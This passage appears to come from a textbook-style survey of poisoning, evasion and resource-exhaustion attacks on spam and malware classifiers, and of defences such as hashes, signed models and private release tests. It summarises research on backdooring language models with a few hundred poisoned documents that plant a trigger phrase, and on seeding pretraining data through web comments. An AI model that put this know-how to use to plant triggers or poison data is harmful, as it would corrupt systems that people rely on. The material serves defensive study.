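| Monotone neural network | EMBER | 87.4% | 71.5% |
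| Boosted trees | EMBER | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | EMBER | 92.7% | 73.5% |

With the hand-picked features, monotonicity lowered the neural network's AUC by 21 points and the boosted trees' by 16. Nearly all the measured resistance came from the features, since the ordinary network using the same 40 features also stopped every attack. In return for the lower accuracy, monotonicity gives the operator a proof that covers attacks nobody has tried yet. On EMBER, the monotone detectors were less accurate and easier to evade than the ordinary ones, because the attacks could lower some feature values.

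A less drastic approach is to drop the features that attackers are known to lower. Gimenez and colleagues collected 1,033 altered files and removed every EMBER feature that had decreased in any of them. With the remaining features, an ordinary random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, reached an AUC of 95.2%, and none of the attacks succeeded. But because the forest is not monotone, this result holds only for the attacks they tested.

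A method called ERDALT repairs some features instead of dropping them. If an attacker can replace one system call with an equivalent one, the count of the first call falls and the count of the second rises, but their sum stays the same. ERDALT learns such combinations from examples of attacks and feeds them to a monotone network. It reached an AUC of 93.0%, and every attack failed on 96% of the malware. Adversarial training of a random forest achieved about the same resistance with an AUC of 97.6%, so ERDALT has no proven advantage in practice yet.

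In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) claim to have removed most of the loss for Android. They cite an earlier monotone detector by Incer and colleagues, whose detection rate was about 13% lower. The new detector, MalSets, converts the name of each feature in an app into a list of numbers and processes each feature separately. In each position, it keeps the largest number that any feature produced, then adds up these maxima using non-negative weights. An inserted fragment can raise a maximum but not lower one. The part that processes individual features doesn't have to be monotone, which gives MalSets more freedom to fit the data than earlier designs had.

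MalSets works from the names of features, so it can also use those that first appear after training, which made up 85% of the distinct features in the test period. Herzog and colleagues report that it matched the state of the art on unaltered apps and that none of five attacks evaded it, even with up to 100 inserted fragments per app. The proof already implies that the attacks would fail, so the accuracy is the more informative result. MalSets can't count harmless features in an app's favour, and it would do badly on malware that differs from harmless apps only in what it lacks.

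The proof for MalSets does not cover removing or disguising features, although Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can do both. Packing, which compresses or encrypts a program until it runs, can hide much of the evidence from any detector that doesn't run the file. Detectors that observe running programs would be less vulnerable to packing, and *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (2018) applies monotonicity to them. Gimenez and colleagues and Herzog and colleagues both measured accuracy on research collections, which can't show an operator how many legitimate apps a monotone detector would block in a real app store.

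## Laboratory experiments on making a classifier unreliable

The attackers described so far wanted to get particular inputs past a classifier that otherwise kept working. An attacker can also make the classifier so unreliable that its users switch it off, which lets everything through. An attacker who contributes training data may be able to do this by causing false alarms, and one who can only submit inputs may be able to do it by making the classifier too slow to use.

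### How ordinary words ruin a spam filter

In their SpamBayes experiments of 2008, Nelson and colleagues assumed an organisation that filters everyone's mail with one copy of the program and retrains it regularly on the mail it receives. The attacker can write anything in the body of her messages but has little control over the headers. The organisation labels all her messages as spam, which is correct. The attack works as follows:

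1. The attacker sends messages that contain a huge number of ordinary words, such as a whole English dictionary.
2. The organisation adds these messages to its training data as spam.
3. At the next retraining, SpamBayes counts how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. Ordinary words now occur in more spam than before, so their spam scores rise.
4. New legitimate messages contain many of these words, and the filter blocks them.

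If $N_S$ and $N_H$ are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training data, and $N_S(w)$ and $N_H(w)$ are the numbers that contain the word $w$, the word's score is

$$P_S(w)=\frac{N_S(w)/N_S}{N_S(w)/N_S+N_H(w)/N_H}.$$

A score near 0 indicates legitimate mail, and a score near 1 indicates spam. The next table shows the formula's scores for two invented words in a training set of 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, before and after the attacker adds 101 messages containing both words.

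| Word | Legitimate messages with the word | Spam with the word, before the attack | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 1,000 | 100 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Less common | 20 | 2 | 0.09 | 0.83 |

The common word's score hardly changes, because the word appears in 1,000 legitimate messages. The less common word changes from a sign of legitimate mail to a sign of spam. SpamBayes combines the scores of at most 150 words in a message, those that most strongly indicate either spam or legitimate mail, into a number between 0 and 1. By default, it treats a message as legitimate up to 0.15, as spam above 0.9, and as "unsure" in between. A message with enough of these less common words will therefore end up in the wrong folder.

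The researchers tested the attack on a public collection of real email, using 10,000 training messages, half of them spam. When the attacker contributed 101 messages, or 1% of the data, and drew their words from a list of 90,000 common in Usenet newsgroups, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. Using words from an ordinary dictionary did less damage because it lacks the slang and misspellings common in email. The attack had little effect on how the filter classified spam.

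The attacker sent more text than the figure of 1% suggests. At 2%, her 204 messages contained 6.4 times as many words as the 10,000 original messages together, so each was as long as about 300 ordinary ones. A limit on message length would force her to spread the words over many more messages. Nelson and colleagues believed an attacker could adapt to such checks, but did not test this.

Spammers who only want to disguise their own messages could have a similar effect by accident. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a 2004 experiment in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam they used to train and test a filter. The share of flagged messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

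### Rejecting examples that lower accuracy

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which measures how much harm a new message would do to the filter before adding it to the training data. The operator trains one small filter on 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new message, then compares their errors on 50 other messages with known labels. The operator repeats this comparison five times with different samples and discards the new message if it causes too many additional errors. The training sets have to be small because adding one message to 20 can do visible damage, while one among 10,000 changes almost nothing.

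In the first test, every dictionary message lowered the number of correctly classified legitimate messages by at least 6.8 on average, while none of the 120 ordinary spam messages lowered it by more than 4.4. A threshold between these values separated all the dictionary messages from the ordinary spam.

Members of the team later repeated the test with larger samples. RONI still caught every dictionary message, but it also rejected about 3% of ordinary mail. Without an attack, a filter trained on the remaining messages recognised 95% of legitimate mail instead of 97%, although it caught more spam. Training took about 100 times as long, though they had not tried to optimise the program. RONI may also slow the filter's learning, because a new type of spam that resembles legitimate mail could look harmful in the comparison.

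RONI fails when the attacker wants to block one particular message, such as a rival's bid for a contract. The attacker fills her spam with words she expects the bid to contain. In a test with 20 target messages and 300 attack messages, guessing 30% of a target's words was enough to change the verdict on 60% of the targets. The attack messages did little harm to other mail, so RONI could not distinguish them from ordinary spam.

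Suciu and colleagues found the same weakness in an Android malware detector. Their attack, StingRay, adds a few features of one chosen malicious app to harmless apps, which keep their correct label. When the detector trains on enough of these altered apps, it learns to pass the malicious one. An attacker who knew everything about the detector succeeded half the time, using 77 apps on average, and the detector's overall performance fell by only about 1%. RONI undid none of the 97 successful attacks on which it finished running. A version that measured only the effect on the misjudged app undid 15%, but an operator can use it only after finding out which app the detector misjudged. Suciu and colleagues ran RONI without a separate set of clean test examples, which made its task harder than in the spam experiments.

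Limiting what the attacker knew or could change worked better. StingRay's success rate fell from 50% to 12% when the attacker knew only 60% of the features, and to 32% when the attacker could alter only the app's manifest, the file that lists its permissions and components. The operator can therefore make this attack harder by drawing features from several unrelated sources and keeping some of those sources secret.

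### Misleading antivirus labels

In the previous experiments, the attacker accepted whatever labels her examples received. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who manipulates the labels without access to the people or programs that train the detector. Many developers collect Windows files and their labels from VirusTotal or from datasets based on it, such as the original EMBER dataset, whose labels come from VirusTotal results. Anyone can submit a file to VirusTotal, and paying subscribers can download files that others submitted.

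The attacker in this study can submit files to antivirus engines and read their verdicts. She knows nothing about the detectors that will later be trained on those verdicts, including their features. Antivirus engines still rely heavily on fixed patterns, so she can reverse their verdict with a small change to a file. Learned detectors use broader properties of the file, which that change barely affects. The detector's training data then contains near-copies of a known program with the wrong label, and the detector applies that label to the original program too.

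If altered copies of malware receive harmless labels, the detector learns to pass the original malware, which helps the malware's owner. The detector can also learn to block legitimate software if altered copies of it receive malicious labels. This hurts the software's developer and users and could lead them to abandon the detector.

Yang and colleagues trained eight types of detectors on a collection of about 241,000 files, after setting aside a portion for testing. They obtained labels from 13 antivirus engines and treated a file as harmless only if all 13 labeled it harmless. As targets, they chose 30 malicious and 30 harmless programs, all of which the detectors had classified correctly before the attack.

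| Altered files per target | Share of training data per target | Malware passed | Honest software blocked | All targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.004% | 54% | 58% | 56% |
| 25 | 0.015% | 84% | 80% | 82% |
| 100 | 0.06% | 97% | 88% | 92% |

The 0.06% share is for one target, and attacking all 60 at once took 3.7% of the training data. In a separate test, 100 altered files for each of two programs made all eight detectors let the WannaCry ransomware through and block the main scanning program of Kaspersky's antivirus software.

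The detectors' average F1 score on other files was 97.4% without the attack and never fell below 97.2% with it. An operator who checks only overall accuracy would therefore miss the attack, even with clean test data. Users do notice the dictionary attack, because it makes the filter fail on so much of their mail.

The researchers also submitted altered versions of the 60 targets to VirusTotal, which uses more than 70 engines. Average detections of the harmless programs rose from zero to 25.9. Many dataset builders label a file malicious once about ten engines flag it, so an attacker can obtain false malicious labels in practice. The evidence that an attacker can get malware labeled harmless is weaker. Average detections of the malware fell from 52.4 to 29.4, which is still far too many for a harmless label. Raising the threshold would not solve the problem, because the two averages after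 alteration are so close that a threshold high enough to clear the harmless programs would probably also clear much of the malware.

Yang and colleagues tested six defences against the strongest attack. Five were filters that removed the 5% of training files in each class that looked most suspicious, each by a different measure. The sixth was partition voting. The attack's average success rate was 92% without a defence and between 82% and 87% with one. The filters remove files that stand out, but the attacker's files resemble ordinary ones. Partition voting was unlikely to work in this test because, with five models, its certificate can cover at most two added examples, and the attacker added 100 per target.

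The paper also proposes measures that the researchers did not test. Dataset builders could record where each file came from, limit the number of near-copies, and run or inspect files whose labels are close to the threshold. The table gives a rough idea of the possible effect of limiting near-copies, since the attack's success rate fell to 56% with five altered files per target. Such a limit could also exclude legitimate files, because software firms submit many similar versions of their programs.

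All these success rates apply only if the developer collects the attacker's files. A developer who removes duplicates, or who waits a few weeks and rescans the files, might exclude many of them or correct their labels. The experiments do not show how often false labels would remain after these steps.

### Shares and fixed numbers

Some poisoning results give the attacker's contribution as a share of the training data, and others give it as a number of examples. The difference matters when the defender collects more honest data. An attacker who needs a fixed share must contribute ten times as much to a training set ten times as large, but the extra data offers no protection against an attacker who needs only a fixed number of examples.

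Under the SpamBayes formula, the number of messages an attacker needs grows with the training set for some words but not for others. The formula uses only shares, so if every other count in the example grows tenfold, the attacker must send 1,010 messages instead of 101 to give the less common word a score of 0.83. Kearns and Li's limit for malicious errors is also a share. But a word that never occurs in legitimate mail gets a score of 1 however large the training set is. SpamBayes pulls the scores of rarely seen words toward a neutral value, but this correction depends on the number of messages that contain the word, not their share. A few dozen messages would therefore have the same effect among ten million as among ten thousand.

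The number of poisoned documents needed to attack a language model can stay roughly fixed as the model and its training data grow. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred poisoned documents were too few at any size, but 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. The models still behaved normally without the trigger, so this does not show that 250 documents could make a language model, or a spam filter, unreliable in general.

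| Experiment | Attacker's examples | Share of training data | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpamBayes, Usenet words | 101 | 1% | 36% of legitimate mail misclassified |
| StingRay, Android detector | 77 on average | About 0.1% | Half of the chosen apps misjudged |
| Antivirus labels, per target | 100 | 0.06% | 92% of the chosen programs misjudged |
| Language models | 250 | 0.00016% for the largest | Gibberish after the trigger |

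The shares fall as the attacker's aim narrows. To make a filter misclassify ordinary mail, she has to outweigh the honest messages that contain the same words. Almost no honest messages contain a rare trigger phrase, which probably explains why clean data offered so little protection. Attacks on a chosen program fall in between, since honest training data may include similar programs. Yang and colleagues varied the number of altered files but not the size of the clean training set, so their results do not show whether a larger clean set would help.

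### When a classifier learns from its own verdicts

Nelson and colleagues describe three ways an attacker's mail can enter the training data when an organisation retrains its filter. If the organisation retrains on all its mail, everything she sends is included. If staff label a selection by hand, her messages are included and labelled as spam, which the dictionary attack requires. If the organisation retrains only on the filter's mistakes, she may be able to write attack messages that the current filter misclassifies.

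Retraining can also turn a small error into a large one. If a filter wrongly blocks some invoices and is then retrained on its own verdicts, the next version learns that such messages are spam. It blocks more of them, and those verdicts become labels for the following round.

The table shows an invented example. A company receives 1,000 invoices a week, and its filter wrongly blocks 20 of them at the start. The filter retrains every week, and each invoice labelled as spam in one week causes it to block 1.5 invoices in the next.

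| Source of labels | Start | After 2 weeks | After 4 weeks | After 6 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The filter's verdicts only | 20 | 45 | 101 | 228 |
| Users correct half of the wrong verdicts | 20 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| Users correct half, and an attacker falsely reports 10 other invoices a week | 20 | 38 | 47 | 53 |

In this example, the error grows if users correct fewer than a third of the wrong verdicts and shrinks if they correct more. The false reports in the last row keep the error from disappearing. The number of blocked invoices levels off at 60 a week, three times the starting number, although the attacker never reports more than 10. The factor of 1.5 is arbitrary, and a real filter's factor would depend on how similar the invoices are and how much weight the filter gives to new data.

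Users also report some kinds of error more than others. Nelson and colleagues assume that people read most of their inbox but rarely look in the spam folder. Users will therefore notice and report missed spam more often than blocked legitimate mail, which is the kind of error in the table. A filter that depends on their reports may gradually become too strict even without an attacker.

The operator can interrupt the loop by having people label a random sample of blocked messages, though this takes their time and reduces users' privacy. Limiting each account's influence on the training data would reduce the effect of false reports, but only as long as new accounts are hard to get. A hand-labelled test set that never enters the training data would reveal the growing error on invoices if it contained enough of them. RONI also needs trusted labels, because if the filter labelled its comparison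 messages, RONI would favour new messages that repeat the filter's mistakes.

### Inputs that waste computing time

An attacker who cannot influence the training data can still try to exhaust the computers that run the classifier. *Sponge Examples* (2020) introduced inputs designed to make a neural network use as much time and energy as possible. The paper calls them the first denial-of-service attack on the machine-learning part of a system. The attacker makes each request take more computation, rather than flooding the server with requests as in a conventional denial-of-service attack.

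The damage depends on the type of network. Sponge examples often increased language models' running time and energy use by a factor of 30, but raised the energy use of image models by at most 8%. Many language models split text into small pieces and generate their answer piece by piece, so an unusual input can require many more steps. An ordinary image classifier performs nearly the same calculations for every picture. Many spam and malware classifiers also return a single verdict instead of a long answer, so they may be closer to the image models. The risk is greater if the operator uses a language model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

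The largest slowdown came from an experiment in which the attacker had little access and could not see inside the model. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) reports that a single input increased the response time of a commercial translation service from about a millisecond to several seconds, a factor of several thousand. This is one case, and the factor of 30 came from models whose internals the attacker could see.

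The survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) explains that an attacker without inside access usually improves such inputs by trial and error, using genetic algorithms that combine and alter the most successful ones. Each trial needs an answer from the target, and the answers arrive more slowly as the inputs get better, so the search can take too long to be practical. A limit on queries would slow it further.

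An attacker can also build the slowness into the model. In *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022) changed the training process so that the finished network used more time and energy on every input, which almost cancelled the benefit of specialised hardware. The attacker must control some of the updates to the model during training. A contractor who trains the model would have this control. A participant in federated learning, where many people train a shared model on their own devices and send in their updates, might also have it, but someone who only submits spam would not. Cinà and colleagues found that repairing a poisoned model may cost more than most users can afford.

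### Time budgets and unfinished checks

An operator can reduce the damage by setting a time limit for each input and stopping any check that exceeds it. Suppose a server checks one message at a time and normally needs 10 milliseconds, so it handles 100 messages a second. If 1% of messages take 30 times as long, it handles about 78. If they take three seconds each, it handles about 25. With a limit of 50 milliseconds, it would handle about 96 in either case.

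The budget protects the server, but the operator must decide what to do with messages the filter did not finish checking. If the system passes them, a spammer can evade the filter by making her messages slow to check, without learning what the filter considers harmful. If it blocks them, honest people whose messages are unusually long or complicated will lose mail. In the earlier example with a million messages, if one harmless message in a thousand ran out of time, blocking those messages would roughly double the 990 false alarms and reduce the share of correct alarms from 91% to 83%.

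The operator could instead send unfinished messages to a simpler and faster model. This avoids both extremes, but it lets the attacker choose which model classifies her message, and she will choose the simpler one if it is easier to fool. The simpler model would therefore need to be strict, which would cause it to make more mistakes on honest messages.

A separate queue with its own computers gives difficult messages more time without delaying the rest. How well this works depends on how long the system can wait. Most people would accept a delay of a few minutes for an occasional email, and a company can usually wait for a new program to be checked before installing it. A network intrusion detector that has to stop an attack in progress can't hold traffic for that long. The queue also needs a limit, or the attacker will fill it and the operator will again have to choose between passing difficult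 messages and blocking them.

The choice between passing and blocking unfinished messages becomes riskier if each message's time budget includes time spent waiting in the queue. An attacker who fills the queue with slow messages can then make everyone else's messages run out of time. A system that passes unfinished messages would let through spam from other senders, and one that blocks them would stop legitimate mail it had never begun to check. Counting only computing time avoids this, and a combined budget for all messages from one account would also limit how much of the server a single sender can occupy.

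## Checks that detect tampering with data and models

The poisoning experiments above assumed that the attacker's examples would reach the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied how an outsider could get such examples into large public collections of images and text. They found that $60 would have bought control of tens of thousands of pictures in one collection. An operator can look for such tampering by comparing files with an earlier record, testing the finished model, or having people and systems check one another's work.

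### Expired domains

Many image collections are too large, or legally too risky, to distribute as files, so their maintainers publish a list of web addresses with a caption for each picture. People training models download the pictures themselves. The pictures can change after the list is published. If a website's owner lets the domain name expire, anyone can buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and later users see different data.

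The table shows some of the collections examined. The last column gives the smallest share of each collection that an attacker could control by spending $1,000 on domains.

| Collection | Year | Pictures | On expired domains | Controllable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.1 million | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| Conceptual Captions (CC-3M) | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% |
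| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 million | 0.29% | 0.01% |

Older datasets tend to be easier to poison, but new ones are also vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

To find out whether people still downloaded these collections, the researchers bought six expired domains from each and logged the requests, without serving any pictures. They identified more than 800 downloads that an attacker in their position could have poisoned. They also trained a model on a private copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 pictures (0.00025% of the total) but kept the captions. Attacks meant to make the image generator Stable Diffusion's safety filter flag a chosen picture succeeded more than 90% of the time. The researchers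 searched two collections for signs that someone had already poisoned them this way and found none.

A phishing detector could have the same weakness. If engineers train it from a list of labelled web addresses and download the pages long after the labelling, whoever owns the addresses by then controls the content it learns from.

### Edits timed before a snapshot

Wikipedia's volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but many people train models on snapshots of the site, which keep any vandalism present when a page was copied. A program makes the English snapshot twice a month, copying articles in a fixed order at a steady speed. Carlini and colleagues could therefore predict when it would copy a given article, in most cases to within about 30 minutes. About 32% of corrections take more than an hour, so an edit made shortly before the predicted time has a fair chance of getting into the snapshot.

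They estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles this way. For the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2% and the maximum 25.3%. They calculated these figures from records of past edits, without making any edits themselves. The estimates leave out account bans and limits on editing speed, which would probably keep a real attacker well below these percentages.

Wikipedia could make each snapshot by copying articles in random order over 24 hours. Moderators take 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, so about 90% of articles would be safe from an edit made at a random time, unless the attacker kept restoring it from new accounts. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply the corrections trusted moderators made in the meantime. Extending the review time from five minutes to a day would raise the share of malicious edits they undo from 50%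 to 90%. Neither measure helps much with rarely read articles, or with edits that look correct to a human reader. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem, but Carlini and colleagues do not report any change to the snapshots.

### Cryptographic hashes

A user can detect a swapped picture by comparing hashes. With a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, changing one pixel produces an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash. The maintainer computes $h = H(x)$ for each file $x$ when adding it to the collection and publishes $h$ with the file's address. The user downloads a file $x'$ from that address, computes $H(x')$, and discards the file if $H(x') \neq h$.

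Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten datasets in their original study about the attack, and six of the datasets now come with SHA-256 hashes of their images. Three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the study had no hashes. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, which made about 75% of the requests they had logged, but users have to turn it on. Hashes only help if someone checks them. FaceScrub and the older PubFig already had hashes, but for each dataset, only one of the six most popular download programs could check them.

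The check also discards harmless files. Of the 3.3 million pictures in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Requiring exact matches would therefore discard 62% of the available pictures. Website owners often resize or recompress pictures, which changes the hash. Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes, but an attacker can construct a poisoned picture that has the same perceptual hash as the original.

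A hash can only reveal that a file changed after the maintainer recorded it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied text that is malicious before anyone records it, namely comments that an attacker posts on other people's web pages. They estimated the chance that such a comment ends up in the training data of a language model in three steps:

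- 3.4% of the pages in a large web crawl had comments.
- On 71.9% of those pages, the comment survived the conversion of the page to plain text.
- Of the pages that got this far, 5.5% passed the filters that remove low-quality text.

Multiplying these shares gives 0.13%, about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in a recent training collection. An attacker would have to comment on roughly 190,000 pages to place the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed for their trigger phrase. Automated posting makes this feasible. Graf and colleagues simulated the comments instead of posting them. Their first figure counts every page with comments, so moderators and login rules would lower the result. Hashes would not lower it, because the comment is already part of the page when the crawler arrives.

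### Signed manifests and signed models

Someone with write access to a stored collection could replace both a file and its hash. A digital signature prevents this as long as the attacker doesn't have the signer's private key. The procedure has four steps:

1. A program computes the hash of every file in the collection.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list, called a manifest.
3. The signer uses a private key to compute a signature for the manifest.
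4. The user checks the signature with the matching public key, recomputes the hashes of the files received, and compares them with the manifest.

If an attacker changes a file, its hash no longer matches the one in the manifest. If she changes the manifest too, the manifest's signature is no longer valid. Engineers call data protected this way tamper-evident, because the checks can detect an unauthorised change but can't stop it.

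The same procedure works for a trained model. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a common format for signing models, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. The signature is a separate file, so nobody has to repackage the model, and one manifest can cover the model's weights, configuration files and datasets.

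A signature protects only the files it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and settings that publishers often leave unsigned, and notes that signing the whole release and checking the signature at the time of use would prevent it. For a spam filter, the signed manifest should include the preprocessing code and the threshold. An attacker who raised the threshold from 5 to 50 in an unsigned settings file would let almost everything through without changing the model.

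Attackers can steal private keys, and insiders can misuse them. The signing service Sigstore therefore issues certificates that are valid only long enough to sign one model. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that each certificate names the person or training program that requested it, and a public log records every signing. A company that watches the log can spot unapproved releases in its name. Google (2025) recommends this method partly because the log ensures that every user gets the same model.

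A model's signature remains valid after the model is out of date. An attacker who controls the storage could replace this month's detector with last year's, which has a genuine signature but misses newer malware. The operator can prevent this by pinning the hash, which means writing the hash of the one acceptable version into the deployment settings. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) proposes using pinned hashes and signatures together.

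The table shows what each method can and can't detect.

| Method | Detects | Does not detect |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of each training file | A file that changed after the maintainer recorded it | A file that was malicious when recorded, or a file replaced together with its hash |
| Signed manifest of the training data | Changed files, missing files and replaced hashes | Malicious files that were already on the list |
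| Signed model | A model that changed after signing | A model trained on poisoned data, an older signed model, or a dishonest signer |
| Pinned hash of the model | Any version except the chosen one | A chosen version that was already poisoned |

The dictionary messages sent to SpamBayes and the altered programs submitted to VirusTotal would pass all of these checks, since nobody changed them after they arrived. A manifest would still help once someone discovered the attack, because it shows which model versions were trained on the attacker's files.

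### How far model signing has come

Publishers have started to sign their models, but users rarely check the signatures. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes a prototype on the model-sharing site Kaggle that signs models automatically when their authors upload them. The OpenSSF working group responsible for the project reports that IBM and Cohere have adopted model signing, and it plans to integrate signing with more model-sharing sites (AI/ML WG, 2026). The package page for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) still lists the software as alpha, an early stage of development.

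Kliukovkin reported in July 2026 that operators still had to check signatures by hand when a server downloaded a model. Computing time is no obstacle if the model is hashed during the download, which added less than 0.1% to the delivery time in Kliukovkin's measurements. Hashing it in a separate pass afterwards added up to 53%.

Signatures on the original model also don't cover versions that someone else has converted. Many people run language models that a third party has compressed. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most popular repositories of such files and found that none recorded enough information for an outsider to repeat the conversion and obtain an identical file. The third party can sign the compressed file, but a dishonest one can also put a valid signature on an altered file. Liu and Tsai supplied the missing settings for four repositories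 that disclosed more than most and reproduced seven of eight files exactly, so better records would help. A security firm that compresses its detector to run on customers' phones should sign the compressed version too.

Standards for training data are less advanced. *Sentry* (2025) is a research system that authenticates datasets as well as models. Sharif has submitted a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force that describes a chain of signed statements from the training data to each output, but it is an individual proposal, not a standard.

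### A private test before each release

Testing a model can sometimes reveal that it has learned something false, which hashes and signatures can't do. The operator keeps a set of inputs with trusted labels out of the training data, runs each new version on them, and holds back any version that does much worse than usual. Because this release test examines only the finished model, it takes much less computation than rejection on negative impact, which tests every training message separately. It also covers harm that many messages caused together, but it doesn't identify the messages responsible.

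Suppose the set contains 500 harmful samples, of which the detector normally catches 95%. It will then miss 25 on average. If the misses are independent, the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{500 \times 0.05 \times 0.95} \approx 4.9.$$

The operator decides to hold back any version that misses 40 or more, which is about three standard deviations above the average.

| New version | Average misses | Chance that the operator holds it back |
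|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, as before | 25 | 0.3% |
| Catches 92% | 40 | 52% |
| Catches 90% | 50 | 94% |
| Catches 95%, but misses all 5 samples of one rare pattern | 30 | 3% |

The test catches a general decline to 90% well but is likely to miss an attack on one rare pattern. If the set contains no samples of the pattern, the attack doesn't change the result. StingRay and the attack through antivirus labels both targeted individual programs, so this would be the usual case.

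The operator can learn more from the same samples by comparing each verdict with the previous version's. Five new misses from one malware family deserve a closer look even if the total number of misses is normal. The operator could also divide the set into 25 groups of 20 related samples and raise an alarm at five misses in any group. If the detection rate for one group fell to 50%, this alarm would catch the drop more than 99% of the time, but it would also stop about 6% of good releases. The check protects only the patterns that the operator thought to include.

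Testing for false alarms takes many more samples. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a set of 500 harmless files produces an average of 0.5 false alarms per test, so the operator would hardly notice if the rate tripled. With 10,000 harmless files, the average is 10, and an alert set to trigger at 20 false alarms would catch a tripling about 98% of the time.

The test set has to stay private, because an attacker who knew the samples could design her poison so that it didn't affect how the model classifies them. Developers also shouldn't keep adjusting the model until it passes, since the result would then reveal little about other inputs. The test labels need to come from a different source than the training labels. If both come from the same antivirus engines, the test will count the poisoned model's mistakes as correct. Developers also need to replace the samples regularly, because a detector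 may still catch 95% of old malware while missing most new malware.

These figures are calculations, and none of the studies cited so far measured how often a private test stops a poisoned release at a real company.

### Separating data, training and release

Those studies also did not compare organisations that divide up the work on a detector with organisations that do not, so the case for the remaining checks rests on reasoning about the failures they would catch. Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, proposes adding security questions to the standard documents that describe models and datasets, such as whether anyone has successfully attacked the dataset before. Appel suggests that researchers could test this related measure by attacking systems with and without these documents and comparing the success rates, but had not done so.

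In a company that separates duties, one person approves the training data, another trains the model, and a third holds the private test set and the signing key. A dishonest engineer, or an intruder who has taken over one employee's account, could still train a bad model but couldn't release it alone. This fails if the three collude or if one administrator can act as all of them. It also does little against an outsider who submits poisoned files, because three honest people can pass on the same false labels. A small company may not have enough staff to divide the work this way.

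### A second detector and human reviewers

A second detector can catch inputs that the first misses. If one detector misses 5% of malware, the other misses 10%, and their mistakes are independent, only 0.5% of malware will get past both. Blocking a file when either detector flags it could double the false alarms, so the operator might instead investigate a sample of the files on which the two disagree.

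Different detectors' mistakes are often correlated. In the WannaCry test by Yang and colleagues, the same false labels misled all eight detectors, which had trained on the same data. A second detector therefore needs different training files and a different source of labels, as well as a different algorithm. Even then, it gives limited protection against evasion, since both detectors may treat the same harmless code as a sign that a file is safe.

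Human reviewers can decide cases where a detector's score is close to the threshold. This helps with ambiguous files, but a successfully poisoned model may score the attacker's file as clearly harmless, so the file never reaches a reviewer. Reviewing is also slow. If a filter sends 0.5% of a million messages to reviewers and each takes a minute, the review takes 83 hours.

Some of that time would be better spent reviewing a random sample of the messages the filter passed. In the earlier example, with 10,000 harmful messages in a million, a sample of 1,000 passed messages would contain an average of about 0.5 harmful ones at a 95% detection rate. If the rate fell to 50%, the average would rise to about five. Reviewers could notice that change, but probably not an attack that lets through one particular program. The same things that fool the detector may also fool reviewers, especially if they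 see its verdict before they decide.

### Logs that operators cannot alter

An employee who has tampered with a model may also try to delete the evidence. A log can make this detectable if each entry includes the hash of the one before:

$$h_n = H(\text{entry}_n,\ h_{n-1}).$$

In a hash-chained log, changing an old entry changes its hash and every later one. The operator could recompute the whole chain to hide the change, so someone outside the company has to keep a copy of the latest hash. If that copy doesn't match the log's hash for the same entry, the log has been changed.

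Such a log can show who approved a dataset, which model trained on it, and when a threshold changed. It can reveal later attempts to rewrite this history, but it doesn't prevent anyone from entering false information. If an honest employee approves a poisoned file, the log will show an ordinary approval. The log also won't alert anyone to an attack if nobody reads it, though investigators can still use it afterward.

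### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, the operator gives the new version a small part of the traffic first and increases the share if nothing goes wrong. With 1% of a million messages, the filter in the earlier example receives 9,900 harmless messages and wrongly flags about 10. If poisoning has raised the false-positive rate to 2%, the filter wrongly flags 198, and the operator can withdraw it before it handles the other 99%.

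Missed spam is harder to notice because it triggers no alarm. The operator could run the old and new versions on the same messages and examine those that only the old version blocked, but this doubles the computation. An attacker who poisoned the data to let one program through can also wait until the release is complete before sending it. And if the old version was trained on the same poisoned data, both versions will make the same mistake.

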